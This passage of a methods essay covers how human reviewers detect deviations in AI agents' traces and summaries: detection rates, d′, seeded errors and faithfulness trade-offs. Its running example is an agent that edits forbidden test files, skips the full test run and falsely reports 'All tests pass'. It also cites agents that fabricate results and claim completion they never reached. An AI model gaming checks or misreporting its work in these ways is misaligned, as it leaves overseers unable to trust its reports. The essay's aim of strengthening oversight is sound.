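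*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) suggests questions suited to code, such as asking a developer to explain a central mechanism, point to the relevant changes or predict what happens in an unusual case. No one has yet tested whether the answers add useful evidence in everyday development. For the parser session, one could ask what the agent changed between the last failed test run and the one that passed. Once participants have been asked such questions, they will expect them and read the next trace more carefully than they would at work. Each person can therefore provide only one natural reading, so the experiment needs separate groups and many more participants than the eight or twelve in the studies of agents' traces.

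## Detectability: whether reviewers notice deviations

People in the comprehension experiments knew from the questions where to look. A reviewer who has to approve an agent's work usually gets no such hint. Someone who could correctly answer "Did the agent edit the tests?" may still approve the parser session because they never think to ask.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and d′

The detection rate is the share of real deviations that reviewers report. The false alarm rate is the share of sound sessions that they report as faulty. A study needs both, because a reviewer could reach a detection rate of 1 by reporting every session as faulty.

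In an invented test, two groups review the same 40 sessions, 20 of which contain one deviation each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sessions reported | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Sound sessions reported | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Group B caught more deviations but also raised three times as many false alarms. It may have had a clearer abstraction, or its members may simply have been more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that every session arouses some amount of suspicion, and that a reviewer reports the session if the suspicion passes a threshold. The amounts form one bell curve for sound sessions and another, equally wide, for faulty ones. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines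 it. It follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell faulty sessions from sound ones. For Group A, d′ is −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03, and for Group B it is 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.05 (computed from unrounded values). The groups were about equally good at telling the sessions apart, but Group B needed less evidence before reporting a session as faulty. The index c = −½[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)] measures that threshold, and it is 0.77 for Group A and 0 for Group B.

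Small studies often produce a rate of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could recognize AI teammates, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials.

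### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, is 65% for Group A and 70% for Group B. This makes the groups look similar, although one missed twice as many deviations as the other.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a shift in the threshold in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored the evidence with the AI's help but without a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the conditions. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Their threshold, c, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. Those who only explored the evidence showed no significant shift. A trace summary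 that marks steps as "completed" is also a kind of recommendation, so it could change how readily reviewers approve a session without changing their accuracy.

Accuracy is even less informative when deviations are rare. Suppose that one session in 50 is faulty, the detection rate is 0.65 and the false alarm rate is 0.08. Among 5,000 sessions, reviewers then flag 65 of the 100 faulty ones and 392 of the 4,900 sound ones, so only about 14% of the sessions they flag are faulty. Their accuracy is 91.5%, whereas someone who approved every session unread would be right 98% of the time. The review still helps, because only 0.8% of the sessions they approve are faulty, compared with 2% of all sessions.

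With these base rates, how much people can trust an alarm depends more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise the share of real alarms only to 20%, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 would raise it to 57%. In an experiment where half the sessions are faulty, the original detection and false alarm rates would make 89% of alarms real. A team that used that 89% for planning would badly underestimate the time it will spend on false alarms.

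In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) had people and a language model check traces from agents that monitor simulated industrial equipment for invented, skipped or unsupported steps. The model flagged 141 of the 153 traces that people considered faulty, but also 36 of the 71 that they considered sound. About 80% of the flagged traces were therefore faulty, mainly because most of the traces in the sample were. If only one trace in 50 were faulty, and the model flagged faulty and sound traces at the same rates as before, fewer than 4% of the flagged traces would be faulty.

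### Surviving the abstraction and being noticed

Reviewers can miss a deviation because the abstraction left it out or because they overlooked it. The following decomposition, which comes from no published study, separates the two:

detection = s·n + (1 − s)·r

Here s is the share of deviations that survive abstraction, and n is the chance that a reviewer notices one that survives. If a deviation does not survive, r is the chance that a reviewer finds it another way, such as by opening the log or rerunning the tests. A deviation survives if a careful reader could identify it from the abstraction and the user's instructions. The forbidden edit in the parser session survives if it is labeled "Edit parser tests" but not if it is labeled "Patch".

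Suppose an abstraction preserves 70% of deviations, and reviewers notice 80% of those and find 30% of the dropped ones by other means. The detection rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. The full log preserves every deviation, so its detection rate is the fraction that reviewers notice. If they are tired and notice only half, that rate is 0.50. An abstraction that drops 30% of deviations can therefore be better for review than the full log.

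Adding detail to the abstraction can lower detection. If it raises s to 0.9 but the extra text lowers n to 0.6, detection falls to 0.54 + 0.03 = 0.57. If n and r stay the same, each additional deviation that survives raises the expected number detected by n − r, so preserving a deviation helps less when reviewers would probably have found it anyway.

A misleading summary can also lower r. A reader who sees "All tests pass" in the parser report has no reason to open the log. If r fell to zero in the first example, detection would fall from 0.65 to 0.56 even though the abstraction preserved just as many deviations.

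Someone can measure s without readers by checking each known deviation against the abstraction. A summary's omission rate can't replace s, because it counts every action equally. Measuring n and r requires reviewers and a record of what they opened. The formula leaves out false alarms, which need a separate count.

### Three studies of a web agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, and the third had only new participants.

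In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way. The interface showed the agent's plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions and screenshots. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

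In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. A perfectly faithful summary of the log would have repeated the error. In terms of the decomposition, the deviation was missing from the log before any abstraction took place, so only r could have helped, for example if the participant had looked at the cart.

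Some participants noticed a problem and accepted it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway, and another thought that five of the six relevant recipes were probably enough. A study that counts only final verdicts would record that the first participant failed to notice the problem. It is debatable whether the second participant still considered the missing recipe an error.

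#### Flowchart, citation and specification

The second study tested three shorter versions of completed sessions, which the researchers prepared by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in sequence.
- The citation version explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots.
- The specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum passes did not want to bring guests.

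For each version, participants judged two wrong answers and one right one, with the full trace still available. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected or doubted | Approximate d′ | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 | 0.9 | 391 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 | 0.9 | 390 s |
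| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 | 2.1 | 525 s |

The d′ values are calculated after adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. For the flowchart, this gives z(9.5/24) − z(1.5/13) = −0.26 + 1.20, or 0.9. With the citation version, people caught more errors but also doubted one more right answer, so its d′ is no higher. The specification had no false alarms, and a single one would reduce its d′ from 2.1 to 1.6. Correcting only the extreme rates gives similar values of 1.1, 1.0 and 2.1.

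These values are only rough. Each version had its own three tasks, which were not matched, so the specification may have had easier errors, and one conspicuous error could account for half the catches with any version. Participants could also answer that there was insufficient information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks, so some participants credited with catching an error may only have had doubts. Even if all the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the specification.

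The specification's advantage may also have come partly from the extra time and from consulting the original trace. Participants consulted that trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation version. In the decomposition, errors they found in the trace would count towards r if the specification had left them out.

#### The controlled comparison

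The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full trace. It marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

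Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new interface, or 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The paper does not print the number of errors caught, but its average confidence ratings make it possible to work out the counts, because each average is a sum of whole numbers from 1 to 7 divided by the number of judgements:

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
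| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when catching an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The detection rate was therefore 54% in both conditions, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. This small difference would raise d′ from 1.4 to 2.2, which is a good reason to report the detection and false-alarm rates alongside d′.

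Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that participants found errors faster with the new interface. Their results are compatible with a useful saving of time but don't establish one. For the errors that people caught, the average time fell from 271 to 230 seconds, but the 95% confidence interval for this effect runs from −1.54 to 0.12 standard deviations, so it includes zero. Every other interval for time also contains zero, including the one for all judgements, where the averages were 233 and 221 seconds.

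The evidence on confidence is slightly stronger. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, and the interval for this effect is 0.01 to 1.88. This is the only one of the nine intervals in the results that excludes zero, so the effect could still be due to chance.

If the effect is real, the new interface removes a useful warning. With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so a low confidence rating was a reason to check again. With the new interface, average confidence was almost the same in both cases. The green ticks may have contributed, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The ticks relied on the agent's own account, so the interface showed a tick even if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

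### Showing the process or the outcome

The strongest evidence for showing outcomes comes from the reasons people gave for their mistakes in the second study. Six of the 12 participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows a sensible plan but not whether the agent carried out each step correctly. A specification, which lists requirements, directs attention to what has to be true and can also show that the agent failed to find something. One participant preferred it for this reason, saying that the other two versions conveyed confidence in results that did not deserve it.

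But participants also used the process to find errors. One noticed that the task required the agent to check whether a review's author had children, and that it never did. Others felt lost when reading the specification because they couldn't tell how its items fitted into the session. When eight participants ranked all the displays by how well each supported checking, the full trace came first.

Some faults can't be seen in an agent's final answer. In one of Badave and colleagues' traces, a user asked whether the water flow in a cooling unit had shown any anomalies. The detection tool returned nothing, but the final agent answered that there had been anomalies. That answer is plausible, so a reader needs to see the empty tool result to know that the agent made it up. Skipped, reordered or fabricated steps were the most common kind of fault in that study, making up 38.5% of those that people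 labelled.

A "verified" tick can hide the process in the same way. Of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, 44 had a verification step that approved something it should have rejected. The original errors fell into five categories, including 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and four misread results. A reviewer would have to see what the verifier checked to catch them, because checking a fact's source is different from checking that the agent was doing the right task.

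Outcome checks can also reject good work. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed web sessions that an automatic check had scored as failures. Across four settings, 47 of the 468 rejected sessions had completed the task, often with an answer in the wrong format. They did not review the accepted sessions, so their audit can't show how often the check passed bad work.

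They also found that an agent's account of its own progress is poor evidence of either success or failure. In the setting with the most successes, agents claimed 100% completion in their notes in seven of the 102 failed sessions. Reviewers therefore considered the state of the website first, then the screenshots, the results of the actions and the final answer, and used the agent's notes only as supporting evidence.

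The evidence for outcomes comes from tasks in which the user only wanted a correct answer. In the parser session, the user also gave instructions about how to do the work. For such sessions, I think the requirements should include those instructions, with counts and links to events as in the relabelled parser session. A reviewer could then start from the requirements and still check what the agent did. The third study tested a similar design and did not find a higher detection rate, so this design would need its own test on violations of instructions about how to do the work.

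### Seeded deviations

To calculate a detection rate, researchers have to know which sessions contain a deviation. One solution is to put the deviations there themselves:

1. Collect sessions that appear to be sound, and have people check them carefully.
2. Insert one known deviation into some of the logs, such as an edit to a forbidden file or a missing test run.
3. Make the abstractions from the altered and unaltered logs in the same way, without telling the person or program that makes them where the deviations are.
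4. Check which deviations survive, which gives s.
5. Show the abstractions to reviewers who don't know which sessions were altered, and record what they report and which events they open.

The altered log has to stay consistent. If someone changes "Edit parser" to "Edit parser tests" in one event, the later test results and the diff have to change too. Otherwise reviewers may notice the contradiction instead of the deviation. Making an agent deviate and recording the whole session avoids this problem, but other parts of the session may then also change.

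Reviewers should also have to say where the deviation is. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, required this for short written solutions to reasoning problems. They started with 27 problems that a model had solved correctly in all six formats they were comparing, and inserted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into each of 42 solutions. Participants had to locate the error and then choose its type from five options, three of which were never the correct answer, so a general feeling that something was wrong did not count as detecting the error.

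The 50 participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step solutions. They also reported errors in correct solutions more often when reading the formats they preferred. The solutions averaged only about four steps and needed little structure, so the result may not apply to sessions with hundreds of events, which readers need some structure to follow.

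The detection rate also depends on how obvious the seeded errors are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors of graded severity into scientific papers and had AI reviewers check the papers. Detection generally rose as the errors became more blatant. Three of the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed almost all errors, even blatant ones. The same problem arises with human reviewers. A detection rate of 65% is hard to interpret without examples of the deviations, and the rates for two abstractions are comparable only if both were tested with the same deviations.

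The proportion of faulty sessions also affects detection. Reviewers who have just found deviations in half their sessions will probably look harder than reviewers who have seen 49 sound ones in a row. A test with one faulty session in 50 would be more realistic, but it would take 5,000 reviews to give reviewers 100 chances to detect a deviation. Using a higher proportion and then recalculating the share of alarms that would be real at the expected base rate is more practical, although the detection and false-alarm rates may both change in ordinary use.

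Some reviewers' reports need interpretation even when the deviation is known. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes two tests of whether auditors can find errors in research by AI agents. In the first, an automatic auditor looks for claims the researchers have corrupted, and a program can score it by comparing lists of claims. In the second, people have an hour to review a paper and describe any errors in their own words, so someone has to decide whether each description matches a real error. Researchers should write the matching rules before they see the answers.

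Reviewers may also notice an error without acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) showed experts an AI's assessments of teaching videos, including some with planted errors. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong, compared with 17% when it was right. That may have been reasonable, since experts who reject the AI's assessment don't need to change a rating that was already correct. In a review of an agent's session, noticing an error should lead to a visible action, such as refusing the changes, and a test can record both.

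### How well people agree on what went wrong

Seeding is especially useful because people often disagree about errors that arise naturally. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three trained annotators independently examined 50 failed agent sessions with 1,373 steps. They had to cite specific evidence from the session to mark a step as wrong. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two people, was 0.538 for which steps were wrong. That usually counts as moderate agreement. They agreed less, at 0.378, on whether an error had later been repaired by the agent, had persisted, or had stayed in the record without affecting anything.

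The study counted a step as wrong only if all three annotators had marked it. This makes the 381 errors on the final list fairly trustworthy, but it also means that a step marked by two annotators counts as correct. If the list were used as an answer key, a reviewer's report of such a step would be scored as a false alarm, even though most of the annotators had marked it too.

Agreement was higher when annotators had to choose the one step that caused the failure. Kappa was 0.91 for customer-service sessions, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for coding sessions, which averaged 120. Both figures probably overstate agreement, because the annotators had seen suggestions from three language models and details of why the session had failed, and a shared suggestion can lead people to agree even if it is wrong. The researchers also dropped 24 of the original 110 coding sessions because no two annotators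 chose the same step. Wang and colleagues note that the step people choose often comes after the one where the wrong belief first appeared, so annotators may be agreeing on a consequence of the error.

Raw agreement can hide these problems when people are looking for something rare. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared automatic labels with a person's judgement of whether agents had genuinely verified their results. The person said no for 75 of 81 traces, and kappa was only 0.29.

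Having more people read each session would help, but it takes a lot of time. In Badave and colleagues' study, only one person reviewed each trace, so the kappa of 0.456 measures agreement between that person and a model and can't show how often two people would agree. Those reviews took about 8 to 12 minutes per trace, or roughly 37 to 50 hours for all 225, and three independent reviews of each trace would have taken more than 100 hours. Sessions that last for hours would take far longer to read, and reviewers would probably miss more in them.

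Mistakes in the answer key distort the rates predictably. Suppose that 50 of 100 sessions are faulty, but the key lists only 40 of them. A reviewer who correctly reports all 50 would get a detection rate of 100% but a false-alarm rate of 17%, because 10 of the 60 sessions that the key marks as sound are actually faulty.

Seeding does not remove this problem entirely, because sessions presumed sound may contain unnoticed deviations. Researchers should therefore check every apparent false alarm against the log before calculating the false-alarm rate. The answer key is wrong if a reviewer reports an edit to the tests in a supposedly sound session and the log contains that edit.

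## Weighing faithfulness against reading time

A longer abstraction can preserve more deviations, but it takes the reviewer longer to read. For the parser session, this table compares the phase sequence, the same sequence labelled with target and outcome, and the agent's closing report. The reading times are based on an assumed speed of 240 words a minute.

| Abstraction | Length | Deviations that survive | Unsupported claims | Reading time (calculated) |
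|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase sequence | 9 words | 0 of 2 | 0 | 2.25 s |
| Sequence with target and outcome | 21 words | 1 of 2 | 0 | 5.25 s |
| Closing report | 8 words | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 s |

The labelled sequence shows that the agent edited the tests. Readers can't tell from it that the agent never ran the full test suite, because the last step, Finish, could include a full run. Adding "test files edited: 1; full test runs: 0" would show both deviations and add eight words, or two seconds of reading time.

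A two-second difference in reading time is negligible, but the differences are much larger for real sessions. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) measures how much a reader can learn from texts of different lengths. In the study, a coding agent worked on 37 software issues and reported at four checkpoints in each. A language model extracted facts such as failures, decisions and remaining risks from the full record and wrote questions about them. It then answered the same 4,799 questions from each text, with half credit for partly correct answers. The reading times below assume six characters per word.

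| Text | Average characters | Reading time (calculated) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest report | 2,565 | 2 min | 24% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 5 min | 52% |
| Terminal history | 25,477 | 18 min | 74% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 116 min | 93% |

Reading all the reports instead of only the latest adds about ten percentage points per extra minute. Adding the terminal history gains 1.6 points per minute, and moving from there to the full record gains only 0.2. These rates probably overstate what a person would gain from the longer texts, because the reader was a model, and a person who spent two hours on a log would skip parts and forget others.

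The score also depends on how well the writer uses the space. A structured summary of 3,015 characters scored 45%, nearly twice the latest report's score, although it was less than a fifth longer. In a separate test, a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about their original length, which raised the score by about eight points. An agent's ordinary reports can therefore become more informative without taking longer to read.

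### Combining fitness and precision

Process miners often combine fitness and precision into their harmonic mean, the F-score. *Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs* (2017), a benchmark of mapping methods, lists the F-score alongside fitness and precision.

The F-score can favour a map that hides a deviation. Suppose a map shows the parser session as a straight line and leaves out only event 9, the forbidden edit. Against the original log, this map has one unmatched event and a worst case of 12 + 11 = 23, so its fitness is 1 − 1/23, or 0.96. Its precision is 1 because each step has at most one possible next step.

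| Map | Fitness | Precision | F-score | Shows the forbidden edit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly-follows map | 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Straight line without event 9 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.98 | No |

Both maps use the same log and activity names, so their scores are comparable. The straight line scores higher because omitting one event lowers its fitness only slightly, while the directly-follows map loses more precision by allowing sequences that never happened.

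*Discovering Process Models With Long-Term Dependencies While Providing Guarantees* (2022) adds a third score, activity coverage, to the mean. If this is the share of the log's activities that appear in the map, the straight line covers eight of nine and still has the higher mean, 0.946 to 0.938. The paper assumes users have already removed any rare activities that don't interest them, so it treats everything left in the log as worth showing.

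Putting event 9 back into the straight line would raise all these scores to 1, but the map would then only repeat the log. *Mind the Gap* (2025) illustrates this problem with a similar map.

The harmonic mean of fitness and precision suits an analyst who wants a generally accurate picture of a process and cares about both equally. It is a poor choice for a reviewer because it doesn't account for what the user forbade.

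### Comparing without weights

A Pareto comparison keeps the criteria separate. One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The comparison discards the dominated versions, and the user chooses among the rest. According to *Extending Process Discovery with Model Complexity Optimization and Cyclic States Identification* (2022), users can make that choice visually if there are no more than three criteria.

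None of the three abstractions of the parser session dominates another on surviving deviations, unsupported claims and reading time. The closing report preserves neither deviation and contains two unsupported claims, but the phase sequence doesn't dominate it because the report is one word shorter and so slightly faster to read. If reading times were rounded to whole seconds, the two would tie on time and the phase sequence would dominate the report.

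This method assumes only that the criteria are the right ones, so it is useful when several people with different purposes have to choose. But it can't rule out an unacceptable version, and the final choice still depends on what people value. In *Striking a new balance in accuracy and simplicity* (2021), participants who evaluated process maps clearly preferred simplicity and overall accuracy to fitness, a preference that would not suit a reviewer looking for deviations.

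### Requiring some deviations to survive

A reviewer who knows what would make them reject the work can use a stricter rule. They list the kinds of deviation the abstracted trace must show, discard every version that hides one, and choose the remaining version that is quickest to read. Process miners also use constraints in abstraction. For example, *GECCO* (2021) uses them to abstract detailed event logs.

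If the reviewer of the parser session names only forbidden edits, only the labelled sequence passes, with a reading time of 5.25 seconds. If the reviewer also names missing test runs, all three versions fail, and the labelled sequence must include the two counts to pass.

Applied strictly, however, the rule would keep the counts and drop the sequence, because the counts alone preserve both deviations and take only two seconds to read. That would be ideal if the reviewer had thought of everything, but if the agent had also deleted a configuration file, the counts wouldn't show it. The requirements should therefore include broad categories, such as any change outside the parser. The list in *Auditable Agents* (2026), which includes file operations, external requests, database queries and approvals, could serve as a starting point.

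An abstracted trace should not pass just because it mentions the deviation. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so readers can see that the call happened but can't reconstruct it. Labeling event 9 "Patch" leaves out detail in much the same way.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues found this problem in agents' reports. Two people examined a sample of the information that the model had failed to recover from the reports. One estimated that 55% of it concerned facts that the reports mentioned without enough detail, and the other estimated 59%. Adding another mention didn't improve the model's answers. Adding evidence from the record led to an average score 0.19 higher than adding a mention, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was still 0.14 after excluding cases where the evidence closely matched the wording of the expected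 answer.

### Choosing a level for each audience

In *A Methodology for Aligning Process Model Abstraction Levels and Stakeholder Needs* (2022), Maneschijn, Bemthuis and colleagues at the University of Twente studied how the right level of detail depends on the reader. They made four maps of a simulated process for transporting perishable goods in a production facility. They used the fuzzy miner, an algorithm that simplifies a map by removing connections and grouping activities into clusters.

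Eight experts, mostly academics in logistics, rated the maps from 1 to 5 for usefulness and ease of use. Each expert answered from the perspective of two of eight roles, such as planner or driver, so every role had two ratings.

| Map | Nodes | Connections | Fitness | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (most abstract) | 13 | 21 | 99.8% | 1.80 | 3.15 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 96.3% | 3.27 | 3.47 |
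| C | 38 | 93 | 92.0% | 3.77 | 3.17 |
| D (all activities) | 73 | over 150 | 99.0% | 3.41 | 1.98 |

Map A had the highest fitness but was the least useful, so anyone choosing by fitness alone would have picked a map from which the experts learned very little. The researchers attribute its high fitness to the way it groups 60 of the 73 activities into three clusters.

Map B has the best score for ease of use, but two of the six questions used for that score asked whether the map would help in the person's job. Without those two questions, ease of use falls as the maps grow, from 3.8 for A to 3.5, 2.9 and 1.6.

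The researchers excluded map C, mentioning its low fitness, although it was rated the most useful. After discussing the results, they assigned map B to six roles and map D to the other two, the exception manager and the regulations expert. The exception manager looks for unusual events and their causes, while the regulations expert checks that every required step happened. A reviewer of the parser session has both jobs, since one deviation is a forbidden edit and the other is a missing test run.

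This is only weak evidence that reviewers need the full detail. The assignments rest on the researchers' discussion, and the paper doesn't give the ratings for each role. No one tested whether a person could find an exception in map D, which the experts considered very hard to use. An earlier thesis, *Finding the Appropriate Level of Abstraction for Process Mining in Logistics* (Maneschijn, 2021), concluded that one level was appropriate for all stakeholders. The group has since published *Balancing Simplicity and Complexity in Modeling Mined Business Processes*, which applies the same six-phase method to two case studies.

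### How much of the log an explanation needs

Two of the same researchers and a new co-author later studied how much of a log a language model needs to explain a process (Van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh, 2025, *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction*). They wanted to save computation, but their results also bear on how much detail an overview needs.

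The researchers used five simulated logs of a job shop, a workshop that schedules jobs across machines, each with between 244,000 and 346,000 events. They made maps from the first 10 events, the first 20, and so on up to the whole log. The model Llama 3.3-70B explained each map, named bottlenecks and suggested improvements. A second instance of the model scored each explanation from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the map of the whole log. They repeated this five times for each log and number of events.

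| Events used | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 |
| 100,000 | 7.9 |
| Whole log | 8.0 |

These averages come from the published scores for the separate logs. The paper's text gives different averages for some sizes. For example, it puts the average for 20 events below 5, but the published scores average 5.9.

The first 1,000 events make up less than half a percent of any of these logs, but using them alone gave a score only about one point below the whole log's. A job shop repeats the same operations many times, so a small sample contains much of what a general explanation needs. Van Oerle and colleagues warn that taking the first events may miss rare behaviour and anything that appears late. They also use the scores to compare sizes, not as ground truth, because no person checked them.

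A reviewer should not shorten an agent's log by keeping only the beginning. The first eight events make up two thirds of the parser session and would support a good account of how the agent works, but they leave out the forbidden edit, which is event 9.

### Opening the log only when necessary

Drill-down eases the trade-off, because a reviewer can read a short version of every session and consult the log for only some. *INEXA* (2024), an interactive method for process maps, addresses the problem that analysts can't explore a step in more detail once they have fixed a level of abstraction.

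The average cost is easy to calculate:

average time = summary time + share of logs opened × log time

If a summary takes two minutes to read and leads to a 20-minute log review in 30% of cases, the average review time is 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 minutes, which is 12 minutes less than reading every log. With these times, the summary saves time as long as the reviewer opens fewer than 90% of the logs.

The formula doesn't include which logs the reviewer opens, though, and that determines how many deviations they find. Suppose that ten of 100 sessions are faulty, that the summaries never show a deviation directly, and that a reviewer who opens a faulty log notices the deviation 80% of the time. A helpful summary leads the reviewer to nine of the ten faulty sessions, while an uninformative one leaves them to choose at random:

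| Method | Total minutes | Faulty logs opened | Deviations found | Minutes per deviation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every log | 2,000 | 10 | 8 | 250 |
| Helpful summary, 30 logs | 800 | 9 | 7.2 | 111 |
| Uninformative summary, 30 logs | 800 | 3 | 2.4 | 333 |

The reviewer spends an average of eight minutes per session with either kind of summary. The helpful kind lets the reviewer find nearly as many deviations as reading every log, while the uninformative kind makes each deviation take longer to find than reading every log would. Skipping these uninformative summaries and opening 30 logs at random would find the same 2.4 deviations in only 600 minutes.

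A misleading summary is worse than choosing logs to read at random, because a claim like "All tests pass" gives the reader a reason to skip the parser log and spend the time on another session. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that reports drift toward the plan when the agent departs from it, so readers need the log most when the report is least likely to direct them to it. Part of that drift may come from their formula.

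Readers' own doubts are also an unreliable guide to when they should open the log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found signs that a clearer display can raise people's confidence even when they miss an error. Letting a program decide which logs need opening is safer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log verified. In the parser session, such a program would mark "All tests pass" if it could tell the parser tests from the full suite.

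Drilling down also takes less time if the reader can open a single step. Someone looking for edits to the tests has to open all three Patch steps in the phase sequence, but can go directly to event 9 if the labels include targets.

### When the measure becomes the target

All these measures become less reliable once someone optimizes the summarizing model for them, either by training it on the score or by adjusting its prompt until the score improves. Both methods can raise the score in ways that don't help the reader.

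Copying the source is a safe way to score well on faithfulness. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that models that copied more of the source text tended to get higher faithfulness scores, which makes it unclear whether a higher score reflects better summarizing or just more copying. A summary of an agent's session could copy twenty harmless log entries, make no false statement and still omit a forbidden edit the agent made.

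Automatic graders may also respond to wording unrelated to the facts. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a test for this. The researchers looked for phrases in the highest-scoring summaries, added phrases with no factual content to other summaries, and compared the scores before and after. Anyone who plans to train a summarizer on a grader's scores could run this test on the grader first.

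Setting a target for review time has a different side effect. If developers reward summaries that lead to fewer log reviews, the summaries will tend to become more reassuring, whether or not the sessions are sound. For example, the parser session's closing report would score very well on such a target.

Requiring every deviation on a list to survive in the summary is harder to exploit, but a writer can satisfy the rule by warning of a possible test edit in every summary. Reviewers then either open all the logs or learn to ignore the warning, so the rule needs a limit on false warnings. A writer who knows the list may also cover only what is on it. To detect this, evaluators can plant kinds of deviation that the writer has never seen and report their survival rate separately.

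For simple requirements, a program can take the counts directly from the log, so the writer has no control over them. "Full test runs: 0" would then appear above the agent's report even if the agent claimed there that all tests pass.
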